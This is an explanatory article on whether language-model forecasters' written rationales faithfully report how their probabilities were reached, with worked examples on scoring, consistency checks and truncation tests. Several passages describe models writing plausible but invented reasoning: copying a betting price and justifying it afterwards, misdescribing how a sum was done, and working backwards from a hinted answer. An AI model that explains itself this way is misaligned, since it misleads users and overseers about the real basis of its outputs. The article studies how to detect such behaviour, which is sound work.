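# Faithfulness of written rationales produced by language-model forecasting systems

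## What a forecasting model writes, and what it means for that text to be faithful

A language-model forecaster is a large language model, or a system built around one or more of them, that gives probabilities for future events, such as whether a bill will pass, who will become prime minister, or whether a disease will recede. It usually also writes a rationale, which reads as an account of how it reached the probability. A rationale is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the probability. Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any probability, so a convincing rationale may still be unfaithful, and researchers have had to devise tests for faithfulness.

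### From question to probability

A forecast starts from a precise question with a deadline and a named source that will decide the answer. The system searches for recent news and pastes relevant passages into the model's prompt. The model then generates a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which works through the evidence, and ends with a number, the stated probability. That number comes from a single run, meaning one sampled output. A second run on the same prompt may use different wording and give a probability some percentage points higher or lower, because models generate text partly at random.

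Commercial forecasting systems add more steps to this core. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions, searches, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final figure. Some systems also average or recalibrate forecasts before publishing, so the published probability may not match the output of any single run. The rationale published with it may be a trace, a summary of traces, or text that a model wrote after the number was set.

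In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It answered 7% and gave four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project to end them has a tight timetable, few people will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The FutureSearch system's reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why the answer is 7% rather than 3% or 15%, or show that the system reached them before it chose the number.

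These systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that AIs remain weaker on conditional questions ("if this party wins, will the market crash?").

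Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, argues in *Not So Fast* that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate prices from prediction markets. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but the possibility also matters for rationales. A system could copy a market price, write four paragraphs about viruses and nasal sprays, and be very accurate even though those paragraphs had nothing to do with how it reached its forecast.

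### Scores, odds and a worked example

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 27% scores 0.07 if the event doesn't happen and 0.53 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

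A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events it puts at 30% occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it gives the long-run average for every question, because its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

An invented example shows how reasons combine into a number. Suppose the question is whether a certain merger will close by 31 March, and the base rate is 20%, meaning that 20% of comparable mergers close in the time available. The prompt contains two news articles. One reports that the regulator has cleared the deal. Such a report is three times as likely for a merger that will close on time as for one that won't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The other reports a shareholder lawsuit, which is half as likely for a merger that will close on time, so its ratio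 is 0.5. If the two reports are independent given the outcome, we can combine them with the base rate by converting it to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplying by each ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale (natural logarithms), the forecast starts at −1.39, the clearance adds 1.10, and the lawsuit subtracts 0.69, giving −0.98, which is again 27%. This scale is better for measuring how much a source contributed, because the clearance adds 1.10 whether it comes before or after the lawsuit. In percentage points, it adds 23 if it comes first (20% to 43%) and 16 if it comes second (11% to 27%).

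### Faithfulness as a claim about causes

Suppose a model answers the merger question with 27% and writes that one in five such deals closes on time, that the regulator's clearance raises the probability considerably, and that the lawsuit partly offsets that increase. Quite different processes could have produced this same rationale.

The text could be a cause of the forecast. In that case, the model writes out odds of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.375 and takes its answer from the last line. If an experimenter changed the clearance's ratio in the trace from 3 to 6 and updated the later odds to match, the answer would rise to 43%.

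The trace could also be a by-product. In that case, the model weighs the base rate and both articles while processing the prompt, before it writes anything, and the same internal state then produces both the trace and the forecast. Editing the trace would not change the forecast, but deleting the clearance article from the prompt would lower it to 11% and would normally change the trace as well.

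The text may instead be invented after the fact. Suppose the prompt includes a betting market's estimate that the deal has a 27% chance. The model adopts that figure and then writes a paragraph that leads up to it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of test cases for unfaithful reasoning, calls this post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps built retroactively to rationalise a predetermined answer. In this case, deleting the betting price changes the forecast, but deleting the clearance article does not.

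Someone who sees only the paragraph and the 27% can't tell which history is true. The histories differ in what would happen if something changed, which is why current definitions of faithfulness are causal. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If replacing an assertion with its negation leaves the answer the same, that assertion wasn't relevant. Second, the conclusion must depend causally on the reasoning. Third, the account must be complete, which means disclosing every critical causal factor but not every internal computation. The fourth condition is soundness, meaning correct reasoning. They apply it least strictly, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

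The invented paragraph fails on completeness, because it omits the betting price, and on dependence. The by-product also fails under a strict reading, because the number doesn't depend on the written steps. But Barez and colleagues also summarize their definition as identifying all the causally important factors and correctly describing how they relate, which a by-product can do. This looser reading seems right for the reader of a forecast, who wants to know which considerations moved the number and cares less whether the model had to write them down to use them. However, because the number doesn't depend on the words in a by-product, a source can disappear from the text without changing the number.

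Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew these possibilities as graphs linking the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause graph, the instruction determines both, so the reasoning explains an answer the model reached without it. In full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. In isolation, neither the reasoning nor the wording of the instruction affects the answer. To find out which graph a model follows, one checks whether the answer changes after scrambling the written steps with the instruction held fixed, and then after biasing the instruction with the steps held fixed.

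A single model can follow different causal graphs on similar tasks. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to GPT-4, now an older model. On addition, GPT-4 was right 99.8% of the time, and still 99.4% after its steps were scrambled, but a wrong suggestion in the instruction ("I think the answer is...") lowered accuracy to 82.6%. On multiplication, scrambling the steps cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4%, while the wrong suggestion did not reduce it. The written steps would look equally faithful in both tasks, but the answer depended on them only in multiplication. The same experiments found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers come closer to the causal chain. This is encouraging for newer systems, although the tasks were mathematics and logic, not forecasting. Fu and colleagues still describe what models do as most likely "a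 mixture of reasoning and explaining".

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) show in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* that careful reading can't replace such interventions. They trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, in chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model can print this chain whether it computes the last number from the middle expression or directly from the first. If the 18 is replaced with 30, a model that uses the middle expression answers 11, while one that ignores it still answers 96. Models learned to skip the middle steps when those steps were wrong often enough in the training data. Written reasoning about world events is presumably much noisier than arithmetic, but whether the result carries over from small models to large ones is an open question.

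So consistent text is not enough to show that a rationale is faithful. *RFEval* (2026), another benchmark, requires the reasoning and answer to take a consistent stance and the reasoning to causally influence what follows it. But nobody observes the model's decision process directly. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and verdicts can vary between tasks and models, a difficulty that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats as unsolved.

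### Plausible, accurate and useful

A rationale is plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) was early to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and warned that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Accuracy is how well the forecast matches outcomes, and usefulness is what a reader can do with the text. People often confuse these properties, but one can be present without another.

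A model can give a correct answer with a plausible but untrue explanation of how it got there. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60" with some actual addition, but when asked how it did the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. That error did little harm. In another of their cases, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through a value of 0.8, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 and chosen the 0.8 to fit. A derivation produced this way would reassure a reader even if the hinted answer were wrong.

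A rationale can be faithful even when the forecast is bad. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) planted a made-up news article in a forecaster's prompt. The model usually treated it as real and openly cited it, so on that point the rationale was faithful even though the forecast rested on a falsehood. Or suppose, in the merger case, that two newspapers carry the same agency report of the clearance and a model counts it twice, multiplying by 3 each time. It arrives at 53%, and its rationale shows how. The forecast is wrong, but the faithful rationale is useful because a reader can spot the double counting.

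Faithful text may also be unimpressive. "27%, because that is the betting price" might fully explain how a model reached its forecast, but it would persuade few boards of directors.

In the remaining case, the text is useful whether or not it reflects how the model reached its forecast. The remark that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving is useful even if FutureSearch's 7% had an entirely different basis. But unfaithful text can mislead readers who treat its reasons as grounds for the number. Hindustan Times mentions explicit reasoning as an advantage of AI forecasters because it helps persuade decision-makers. Plausible text can do this without being faithful, in which case it misleads decision-makers about the basis for the forecast.

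### Why mathematics is easier to check

Readers can detect some unfaithful mathematical reasoning from the text alone. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. Anyone who follows the steps can see that they don't produce the answer.

Forecasting rationales can seldom be checked against a correct derivation, because more than one derivation is reasonable. In forecasting a merger, one analyst might start from all mergers of the past decade and another from only those that faced a lawsuit, and both choices are defensible. Rationales also usually omit the last step, from reasons to number. For example, "The clearance helps and the lawsuit hurts" fits a forecast of 35% as well as one of 27%.

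The merger's outcome is little help in judging the forecast or its rationale. If the merger closes, the forecast of 27% gets a poor score, yet events with a probability of 27% happen more than a quarter of the time. With ten such forecasts, chance alone typically shifts the share that come true by about 14 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide the difference between a true rate of 27% and one of 40%. With a hundred, the typical shift is about 4 points, and that difference begins to show. But outcomes test only the numbers, so even a perfect record over a thousand questions would be compatible with entirely invented rationales.

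Training has the same problem. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that detailed, correct reasoning traces for forecasting are hard to obtain, so they train on outcomes alone, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earned a reward. They point out that a model has a 50% chance of success on yes/no questions even with incorrect reasoning, and that training then reinforces the reasoning along with the lucky answer. They turned to open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. That makes the reward less noisy, but it still depends only on the answer, the probability and what happened, not on the trace.

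### The Eternis models and the OpenForesight questions

Much of the direct evidence on forecasting models' rationales comes from experiments that Sarfati and colleagues published in July 2026. The experiments use questions from OpenForesight, a dataset built by Chandak and colleagues. To make its training set, Chandak and colleagues had one language model read about 248,000 news articles and write up to three questions for each. A second model removed questions the article didn't settle and rewrote those that revealed the answer. The final set has 52,183 questions, drawn from about 745,000 candidates. A typical question is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). Prompts usually include five retrieved news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolves so that they don't reveal the outcome.

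In this dataset, the model gives a short answer in its own words and then states its probability that the answer is right, rather than the probability of a yes/no event. If it names Svyrydenko with 0.6, the other 0.4 covers all other candidates together. A correct answer with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². If the model's real chance of being right is c, the expected score is 2cq − q², which is largest when q equals c, so the model does best by picking the likeliest answer and stating its real chance of being right. A new article could make the model switch to a different name but leave its confidence at 0.6, so the forecast can change even when the stated probability doesn't.

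The forecasters are Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and a larger 32B version. The company Eternis made the 8B model by further training Qwen3-8B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes. The experiments on changed evidence and on internal states used the 8B model, while the finding that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins comes from the 32B model. Both are small compared with the models behind the leading systems, and the 8B model is overconfident. On 296 test questions, it stated about 50% confidence on average and was right 37% of the time. Its accuracy was 86 to 94% when the retrieved articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33% when they didn't. Much of its skill therefore lies in picking the right candidate out of the news, so an explanation that omitted the decisive article would omit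 most of the reason for the forecast.

The paper concludes that a model's internal state is a better guide to its forecasts than its words. Its authors work for Eternis and Goodfire, and this conclusion favors Goodfire's business as an interpretability company. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors say they reviewed all the designs and findings. The evidence tests used a compact version of the prompts that isn't public, so outsiders can repeat those tests with the same questions but not the same prompt text.

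## Comparing the rationale with the published number

The simplest way to check a rationale is to see whether it fits the probability published beside it. Anyone can do this without access to the model, but they first have to establish which text and number belong together. Many systems take the text from one step and the number from another, so the two can disagree even if every model's rationale accurately reflects how that model produced its output.

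### How systems produce the number

In the simplest design, the system publishes the trace and stated probability from a single run unchanged, so the published number is the one the model gave with that text.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used two models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The forecasting model reasons in detail and then gives a probability. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then extracts the probability as a number and summarizes the reasoning. The researchers separated these steps because they worried that a rigid answer format would degrade the forecaster's reasoning. But the summary comes from a model that didn't make the forecast, and it may leave out a consideration or a contradiction. Someone who sees only the summary can't tell, so a test of the forecaster's reasoning needs the original trace.

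A number can also come from probabilities inside the model. Models write in tokens (words or parts of words), and before each one they assign a probability to every token that could come next. At the point where the forecast belongs, a model might give "20%" a weight of 0.6, "30%" a weight of 0.3 and "60%" a weight of 0.1. Ordinary sampling picks one of these. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) instead takes the weighted average of all the candidates, here 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 60, or 27%. It uses the weighted standard deviation, about 12 points here, to measure uncertainty. It then adjusts the result with a curve fitted to earlier forecasts and outcomes.

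On 72 test forecasts, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. It also had recent news and trend data, so the improvement can't be attributed to averaging alone. The 27% forecast was not among the model's candidate answers, which makes it hard for a reader to relate to the rationale. If the model writes a trace before the number, the weights depend on that trace. They reflect the model's uncertainty at the last step, but not the different arguments it might have written in another run.

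Averaging over runs does capture those arguments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which ten agents search for news and forecast independently. The system takes the mean of their probabilities. A supervisor model then reads the ten traces, looks for disagreements, runs searches to settle them and proposes a revised forecast with high, medium or low confidence. The revised forecast replaces the mean only if the confidence is high.

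The last step is a correction called Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, so they stretch the combined forecast p away from it by multiplying its log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. Written as a probability, the result is

p^√3 / (p^√3 + (1 − p)^√3).

The value √3 was taken from earlier theoretical work rather than fitted to the test questions, and fitting it could have made the results look better than they were. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, a single run scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs 0.1140 and the supervised version 0.1125. The complete system scored 0.1076, slightly better than the superforecasters' median forecast at 0.1110. So the processing that makes the published probability more accurate also moves it further from anything a model wrote.

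Suppose five runs give 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and the system publishes their median after multiplying its log-odds by 1.7. The median is 0.20, so its log-odds go from −1.39 to −2.36, and the published probability is about 0.09. If the system displays the trace from the 0.45 run, perhaps because it is the most detailed, the rationale supports odds more than eight times the published odds. Even the trace from the median run supports a probability about twice the published one. If the system used the mean, as the AIA Forecaster does, the same adjustment would turn 0.30 into 0.19. Choosing the mean over the median would therefore about double the forecast, and that choice would not appear in any of the five traces.

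The correction can reverse an adjustment that the rationale explains. Alur and colleagues print part of a trace about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, but in the trace the forecast drops from 98% to 97% as a hedge against the small risk that someone would break it in Paris. If the combined forecast were also 97%, the correction would raise it to 99.8%. Readers would then see an explanation for a forecast below 98% next to a forecast of 99.8%.

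Similarly, when the supervisor's confidence is medium or low, the system discards the number that the supervisor's reasoning supports and uses the mean, which has no rationale of its own. To let readers compare a rationale with the published number, a publisher would have to disclose which run produced the text, that run's stated probability, the combined forecast and the correction.

### Guessing the number from the text

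Some mismatches are visible in the rationale itself. In another trace that Alur and colleagues print, about whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month, the system estimates the historical base rate at roughly 61%, forecasts 60%, and describes this as slightly above the base rate when it is slightly below. Most rationales can't be checked this easily. A reader who already knows the published probability can usually see how the text might support it, so a better test is to hide the number from the reader.

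The experimenter deletes the final probability and any phrase that gives it away, such as "about one in four". Readers then get the question, its deadline and the edited rationale, and estimate the probability the writer gave, regardless of their own view. A control group sees only the question. If its guesses come just as close to the published number, the rationale did not help the readers. Running estimates such as "this brings us to 43%" are awkward because they are part of the reasoning but nearly reveal the answer, so it is best to test the text both with and without them.

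The gap is the published forecast's log-odds minus the average of the readers' log-odds. The experimenter judges its size by comparing it with how much the readers disagree. In the merger rationale from the previous section, the base rate is one in five, the regulator's clearance raises the probability considerably, and a lawsuit partly offsets this increase. If five readers infer 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% from it, their log-odds average −0.87, equivalent to about 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

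| Published forecast | Log-odds | Gap from readers' average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −0.99 | −0.12 | 0.3 |
| 35% | −0.62 | +0.25 | 0.7 |
| 9% | −2.31 | −1.44 | 3.7 |

The text fits 27% and 35% about equally well, but it doesn't fit 9%. Recruiting more readers would make the average of their estimates more precise, but it wouldn't make the text less vague. If people take a rationale to mean anything from 20 to 40%, it can't explain why the forecast is 27%.

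If readers' estimates differ greatly from the published forecast, the next step is to compare them with the probability stated in the run that produced the text. If they match that probability, the discrepancy arose in averaging or correction. If they match neither number, the text may omit something that moved the forecast, such as a betting price. Patterns over many questions can also help explain the gap. If a system multiplies log-odds by 1.7, its published forecasts will be further from 50% than readers infer, and the gap will grow as forecasts become more extreme.

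The choice of readers affects the result. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to the same hedging words. If a model uses "unlikely" for 25%, a person may read it as 15%, and the test will show a gap even though the rationale left nothing out. Using a second model as the reader costs less, and it may attach the same probabilities to these words as the first, but then the test doesn't measure what a human customer would understand.

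Models are also poor substitutes for human readers when measuring disagreement. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected judgements from at least 25 people on each of 210 everyday inferences and found that models didn't reproduce the spread of human answers. If model readers agree with each other more than people do, the standard deviation is too small, and ordinary vagueness looks like a mismatch between the rationale and the published number. A sensible compromise is to have people read a sample of the rationales to establish the spread, and to use models for the rest.

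*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models give a probability and a short rationale, but only the probability counts towards the score. Yang and colleagues also had a language model judge the two together, rating how well the reasoning aligned with the prediction. Such a rating can reveal a glaring contradiction, but not whether someone who hadn't seen the number would have reached it from the text.

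Even a close match in the hidden-number test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can write text to fit a number. In the merger case, the model that copied 27% from a betting market and then wrote a paragraph to justify it would pass easily. It may even do better than an honest forecaster whose trace moves back and forth between considerations for and against the merger.

An experimenter can measure how weak the evidence is by giving a model arbitrary probabilities, asking for a rationale for each, and applying the same test to those rationales. Suppose 90% of faithful rationales pass and 80% of invented ones do. If a reader initially thinks a rationale is equally likely to be faithful or invented, a pass should raise the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, and a failure should lower it to 33%. At these hypothetical rates, a failure is stronger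 evidence than a pass, but neither is conclusive.

### Putting related questions side by side

A rationale that fits its own number may still conflict with the system's answer to another question. Suppose a system gives a merger a 27% chance of closing by 31 March, citing a lawsuit. Asked separately whether the merger will fail to close by then, it gives a 60% chance, noting that a regulator's clearance makes failure less likely. Both rationales may read well, but the probabilities add up to 87% when they must add up to 100%.

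Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into ten checks, each with a set of logically related questions and a rule that the answers must obey. They put the questions to the forecaster separately, so it can't adjust one answer to suit another. They measure violations as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy a contract on the merger closing for 27 cents and one on it not closing for 60 cents. Exactly one pays a dollar, so the trader gains 13 cents whatever happens.

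The actual measure assumes a market maker that prices bets logarithmically. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This profit is zero when a + b = 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%, it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. The same ten-point error gives a larger profit when the forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1%, which add up to 90%, give a profit of 0.057.

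They tested each check on 200 sets of questions based on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and on 300 sets based on news articles. The table shows the failure rate on six of the ten checks for o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
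| Paraphrase | Same probability for two wordings | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by how likely B is | 47% | 45% |

The paraphrase result bears most directly on rationales, because rewording a question changes nothing about the world. Some of the paraphrase failures must come from random variation between runs. An experimenter could measure that variation by repeating each question unchanged, then attribute any further movement in the answers to the wording. Failures were about as common with negation as with paraphrase, which suggests that much of the apparent trouble with "not" comes from the same instability.

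Newer systems still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with news search on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For a question and its negation, the mean squared error was 0.047, or a typical error of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility, it was 0.224, or about 47 points. These figures aren't comparable with the failure rates for o1-mini, but they are large enough to affect a decision.

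Processing the forecasts can reduce or create inconsistency while leaving the written reasoning unchanged. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs cut violations on negations and sets of exclusive outcomes by 42%, while Platt scaling increased them by 28%. Scaling can create violations by pushing probabilities away from 50%. For example, if a system gives three rival candidates 50, 30 and 20%, with coherent reasons for each, multiplying the log-odds by √3 leaves the first at 50% but lowers the others to 19 and 8%, so the total falls to 77%. Evaluators therefore have to check the stated probabilities as well as the published ones before attributing inconsistency to the rationales.

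If the stated probabilities conflict too, at least one of them is wrong, but each rationale may still accurately report what the model considered. Asking whether a merger will close may bring up reasons for success, while asking whether it will fail to close may bring up obstacles. Neither rationale is likely to mention the effect of the wording. If a forecast moves from 27% to 40% because the question contains "fail to", the wording is one of its causes, and a rationale that omits a cause of that size is unfaithful by the completeness condition in the previous section. Comparing the two rationales shows which considerations appeared under only one wording.

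Passing the checks is much less informative. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. A system can also repair its numbers afterwards. They built one that asks related questions and replaces the answers with the nearest consistent set, so that forecasts of 50% and 60% for two wordings become about 55%. This improved consistency on the checks it used, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Nor would it change the rationales, which would go on supporting 50% and 60%. (Yuan and colleagues do better by training a model to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them.)

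Consistency gives some indication of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the conditional check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the relationship depends heavily on which check is used. The sample of forecasters was small, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

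### Computing the number from stated components

A more ambitious response is to stop asking the model for a final number. The system collects the components of a forecast, such as causes and their strengths, and a published formula turns them into a probability. The explanation then seems faithful by construction. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) largely follows this design and shows how much faithfulness it can secure.

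CHAIN first builds a map of causes from a collection of texts. GPT-4o-mini extracts links from one passage at a time, such as "regulator's clearance enables merger". Each link has a type (causes, enables or prevents) and a strength between 0 and 1 for how directly the passage supports the link. For each question, the system keeps only evidence available before the forecast date. A language model then picks target items in the map that bear on the answer and marks whether each favours yes or no.

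The system next looks for causal chains of up to four links that end at a target. It multiplies the strengths of a chain's links and discounts evidence that is both old and causally remote. A fact about the target keeps its full weight at any age, but a 100-day-old fact four or more steps away keeps only about a tenth. Facts that recur across sources then get a small bonus. Each "prevents" link reverses the chain's direction. If two chains point the same way and share more than half of their combined links, the system keeps only the stronger one. This guards against the double counting in the merger example, where two newspapers carried the same report.

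CHAIN combines the surviving chains with a rule called Noisy-OR, which treats each chain as an independent chance of producing the effect. Suppose two chains favour the merger, with strengths 0.5 (the clearance) and 0.2 (secured financing), and one chain of strength 0.3 (the lawsuit) opposes it. The combined support is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 0.6, and the opposition is 0.3. CHAIN converts each score s to the log-odds of (1 + s)/2, which gives 1.39 for the support and 0.62 for the opposition, and subtracts the second from the first. The difference of 0.77 corresponds to a causal probability of 68%.

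This calculation has no place for the base rate. With no chains, or with support and opposition equally strong, it returns 50%, even if only one merger in five closes on time. The correction has to come from a second estimate, which a language model makes in the ordinary way after reading a digest of the evidence. The published forecast is

α × (causal probability) + (1 − α) × (model's own probability).

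The weight α rises when the chains are numerous, strong and balanced between the two sides, but Liu and colleagues cap it at 0.6. In the example, their default settings give α = 0.34. If the model's own estimate is 20%, the published forecast is 0.34 × 68 + 0.66 × 20, or about 36%. With those settings, the model's own estimate gets between 40 and 71% of the weight when the system finds any chains, and all of it when the system finds none.

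The method improves forecasts. Liu and colleagues compared CHAIN with 13 alternatives on 128 test questions from each of eight datasets. With DeepSeek-V3, CHAIN had an average Brier score of 0.179 on the four datasets whose sources supplied its causal maps, compared with 0.212 for the best alternative and 0.244 for asking the model directly. On the other four datasets, the scores were 0.219, 0.228 and 0.244, respectively. Replacing the adaptive α with a fixed weight made the Brier score worse on every dataset, though often only slightly. These results concern accuracy and calibration, which a formula can improve whether or not its inputs reflect the model's reasons.

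Readers can follow the arithmetic for the causal part of the forecast. For example, halving the strength of the clearance chain to 0.25 lowers the published forecast from 36% to 32%. This is an advantage over a trace, where deleting a sentence may have no effect or an unpredictable one. But the model's own estimate is as opaque as any other stated probability, and it usually has the larger weight, so a rationale that listed only the chains would usually leave out most of what determined the number.

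The components are also a model's judgements. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano instead of GPT-4o-mini to extract links, and kept the forecasting model and the texts the same, the average Brier score across the eight datasets rose from 0.199 to 0.211. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it rose from 0.174 to 0.215. Two models can evidently extract different links from the same articles, and the formula will process either set without error.

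This leaves room for a model to choose components that suit an answer it already favours. In the merger example from the previous section, a base rate of 20% and likelihood ratios of 3 and 0.5 gave 27%. The model could reach any forecast from 10% to 56% by shifting the base-rate odds and both ratios in the same direction by a factor of up to 1.5. Each shift would be hard to fault on its own. The explanation would show every step of the calculation but not why the model chose those components.

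CHAIN limits this freedom because its extractor assigns strengths to links without seeing the question, so it can't inflate the clearance to support a particular forecast. However, the model that picks the targets does see the question, and it gives its initial confidence in the answer in the same response. The formula doesn't use that confidence, but whatever produced it could also influence the choice of targets. Changing a target's label from favouring yes to favouring no reverses every chain that ends there.

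An experimenter could test for this by adding a suggested answer to the prompt that selects the targets, while leaving the map and the question unchanged. If the model then picks different targets or reverses their labels, it is fitting the components to the suggested answer. The same test applies to the strengths in a system where the model sets them after seeing the question. If a clearance's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the prompt adds "I think the deal will close", the model is responding to the suggestion, because the evidence is no better than before.

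## Removing the reasoning or cutting it short

A rationale can be consistent with its forecast, and that forecast with the system's other forecasts, even if the model never used its stated reasons. A more direct test is to remove the reasoning and see whether the forecast changes.

### Forcing an answer

Reasoning models write their trace inside a block with special markers at each end, and then give their answer. An experimenter who can edit this text can close the block before the model has written anything and begin the line where the probability belongs, so that the model must give a number immediately. This is called a forced answer. To get forced answers from partway through the reasoning, the experimenter cuts the trace of an ordinary run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length (at the end of a sentence), closes the block and asks again. Plotting the forced probability against the share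 of reasoning kept gives a curve from the forecast made with no reasoning to the run's original forecast.

Each cutoff needs several forced answers because forecasts vary by chance between runs of an unchanged prompt. The size of this variation is the noise floor, and smaller changes can't be distinguished from chance. Averaging lowers the noise floor: if single answers typically vary by 3 percentage points, the average of ten varies by about 1 point (3/√10). Plotting a separate curve for each trace before averaging also helps, because one trace may reach the decisive article early and another late. Averaging their abrupt jumps produces a gradual slope that neither trace has.

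Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and counted how often the shortened trace led to the same answer as the full one. They summarized the results as the area above the resulting curve, which is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy school science. It had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. A set of logic questions had the second-largest area, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point.

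Removing a reasoning trace also removes computation, because a model does some processing for every token it writes. The forecast might therefore change because the model did less processing, rather than because it no longer had the reasoning in the trace. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone helps by replacing the traces with rows of dots, and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. Their model is old and its traces averaged four sentences, so anyone testing a current forecaster should repeat the check.

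Later work turned the curve into scores. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of cutting a trace from step i onwards as

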